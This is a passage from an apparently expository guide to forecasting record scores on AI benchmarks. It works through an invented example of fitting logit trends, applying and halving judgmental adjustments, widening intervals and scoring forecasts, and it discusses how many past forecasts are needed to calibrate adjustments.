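4. For each remaining fact, ask two or three people to estimate the effect separately, preferably before they see the baseline. Take the median of their estimates and add up the effects.
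5. Keep half of the total, unless a long record supports another fraction.
6. Set the interval.
7. When the result is known, score the forecast from each stage.

Refitting needs several past record scores. On a new benchmark, one large jump can make the fitted slope implausibly steep, as o3's score did on FrontierMath. In that case, it is better to start from the latest score and use the rate of improvement from other benchmarks.

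### A worked forecast

In an invented example, a benchmark's record was 20% at the start, 29% in month 4, 35% in month 7 and 50% in month 12. In month 13, a forecaster wants to predict the record at the end of month 18. A straight line fitted to the logits of the four scores rises by 0.114 logits a month and gives a baseline forecast of 66.2%. On ten older benchmarks, the same method had a typical error of 0.4 logits over five months. If errors are normally distributed, an 80% interval extends 1.28 times that error, or 0.51 logits, on each side of the baseline, which gives a range of 54% to 77%.

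The forecaster finds five facts that might matter.

The first is that a company has just announced a score of 58%, which counts toward the question but is not in the data. Refitting the line with the new score raises the baseline by 3.5 points, to 69.7%. Adding the full 8-point gain over the old record to the original baseline would give 74%, but this would count 3 of those points twice, because the trend already put the record at 53% by month 13.

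Next, an audit has found that the answer key is wrong for 8% of the questions. Refitting the trend with a ceiling of 92% lowers the forecast to 68.4%.

The companies' schedules also show a major release a few days before the question closes, so the forecaster extends the line to the closing date and the forecast does not change. If the last release had been at the end of month 16, the forecaster would have ended the line there, at 63%.

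The other two facts need judgment. From month 14, the rules will let systems run code. In a trial on a sample of questions, running code raised the record-holder's score from 58% to 68%. One person converts this gain to logits and finds that it equals about 8 points when the starting score is 68%. A second estimates only 5 points, because newer models may depend less on running code. A third estimates 12, because newer models may use it better. The median adjustment is +8 points.

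Finally, a company that set two of the five records has said it will stop reporting scores on this benchmark. The three people estimate the effect at −1, −2 and −4 points, with a median of −2.

The total is +6. Keeping half of it gives +3, and the final forecast is 71.4%.

The announced result rules out scores below 58%, which removes the bottom of the original interval. But the new rules add uncertainty that the baseline's past errors do not include. At 71%, the usual error of 0.4 logits is about 6.4 points. If the adjustment could easily be off by 3 points, and the two errors are unrelated, the combined error is √(6.4² + 3²), or about 7.1 points. The 80% interval becomes 61% to 79%, only slightly wider than the 62% to 78% it would be without this added uncertainty.

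That range may still be too narrow. *Human judgment*, a textbook chapter, explains that people tend to give intervals that are too narrow, probably because they ignore extreme cases, and that having them assign probabilities to extreme outcomes helps. The distribution here implies about a 5% chance of no new record and a 0.2% chance of a score above 85%. A forecaster who remembers how far the MATH record jumped in one day might put the second figure at 3% or 4%, and should raise the top of the range to match.

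Suppose the record turns out to be 73%.

| Stage | Forecast | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| No change from the announced score | 58.0% | 15.0 |
| Fit to the listed records | 66.2% | 6.8 |
| Announced score added | 69.7% | 3.3 |
| Ceiling added | 68.4% | 4.6 |
| Full judgmental adjustment | 74.4% | 1.4 |
| Half of it (final forecast) | 71.4% | 1.6 |

SAS's *Judgmental adjustments to the forecast*, a software company's blog post, recommends recording the forecast at every step like this.

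In the benchmark example, judgment reduced the error by 3 points, but shrinking the adjustment added 0.2 points back, and accounting for the ceiling also made the forecast worse. One result is not a reason to change the method. The ceiling is real, and ignoring it would cause larger errors as scores approach it.

### When the right adjustment is zero

Now suppose the rules stay the same and every company keeps reporting its scores. The corrected baseline is still 68.4%, and the forecaster has four new reasons to change it. A company will release a model in month 16, the industry is buying more chips, the unsolved questions look very hard, and progress has felt faster since the record jumped from 50% to 58%.

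The first five records arrived over 13 months, about one every three months, so the trend already implies one or two more before the forecasting question closes. Companies were buying more chips throughout that period, and the benchmark's questions have not changed.

Progress seems to have sped up only because of the announced score, which is already in the fit. A line through the last three records gives 71%, but the pace from month 7 to month 12 was almost exactly the pace of the whole series. A forecaster whose rule is to average a long and a short window would have a baseline of 70%. Whichever baseline the forecaster uses, the final forecast should equal it, because there is nothing left to adjust for.

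A 5-point change with no information behind it would raise the usual error at this level from about 7 points to 8.6.

### Too few past forecasts

Hardly anyone has enough past forecasts to know what fraction of their adjustments to keep, which is a problem for the fifth step. Suppose a forecaster's adjustments are typically 5 points and the error left after the best correction is typically 7. With n unrelated forecasts, the standard error of the estimated fraction is roughly 7/(5√n), which is 0.63 after five forecasts, 0.31 after 20 and 0.14 after 100. An estimate from five forecasts is too imprecise to distinguish a forecaster who should keep everything from one who should keep nothing. Benchmarks also tend to move together, so 20 forecasts for the same date may provide only as much information as a few unrelated ones.

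Blanc's figures are slightly more encouraging. If a forecaster's bias is large and stable, 10 to 20 past forecasts are usually enough for a regression to improve on the original forecasts, assuming that forecasts and outcomes are normally distributed. A small bias requires far more. Blanc also examined combinations of two forecasts from a large forecasting competition. In about 80% of cases, 25 past forecasts were enough to justify weights halfway between equal weights and the estimated weights.

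Until then, keeping half of the adjustment is a sensible default. The mean squared error rises symmetrically on either side of the best fraction, so keeping half beats keeping nothing if the best fraction is above 1/4, and beats keeping everything if it is below 3/4. The estimates for sales forecasts range from 0.45 to 0.99, and about three-quarters of the adjustment for o3 was worth keeping, so half may be somewhat cautious. Halving the adjustment would have made Cotra's January forecast of METR's time horizon less accurate, because that forecast already moved too little. A forecaster who has measured an effect directly, such as by trying the new rules on most of the benchmark's questions, could reasonably keep more.

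The forecaster can then rely less on the default and more on their own record as it grows. Suppose the forecaster believes that the best fraction is typically within about 0.3 of one half, and the first five forecasts suggest 1.2, with a standard error of 0.63. Weighting each figure by its precision gives the record a weight of 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.63²), or about 18%, and the new fraction is about 0.63. If 20 forecasts suggested the same 1.2, the fraction would be about 0.84.

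The quickest way to build a record is to forecast several benchmarks every month, a few months ahead, and measure the errors in logits so that results at different score levels are comparable. Forecasters can test the baseline on past scores, since a fitting rule gives the same answer today as it would have given two years ago, but they can't test their own adjustments this way because they already know what happened.
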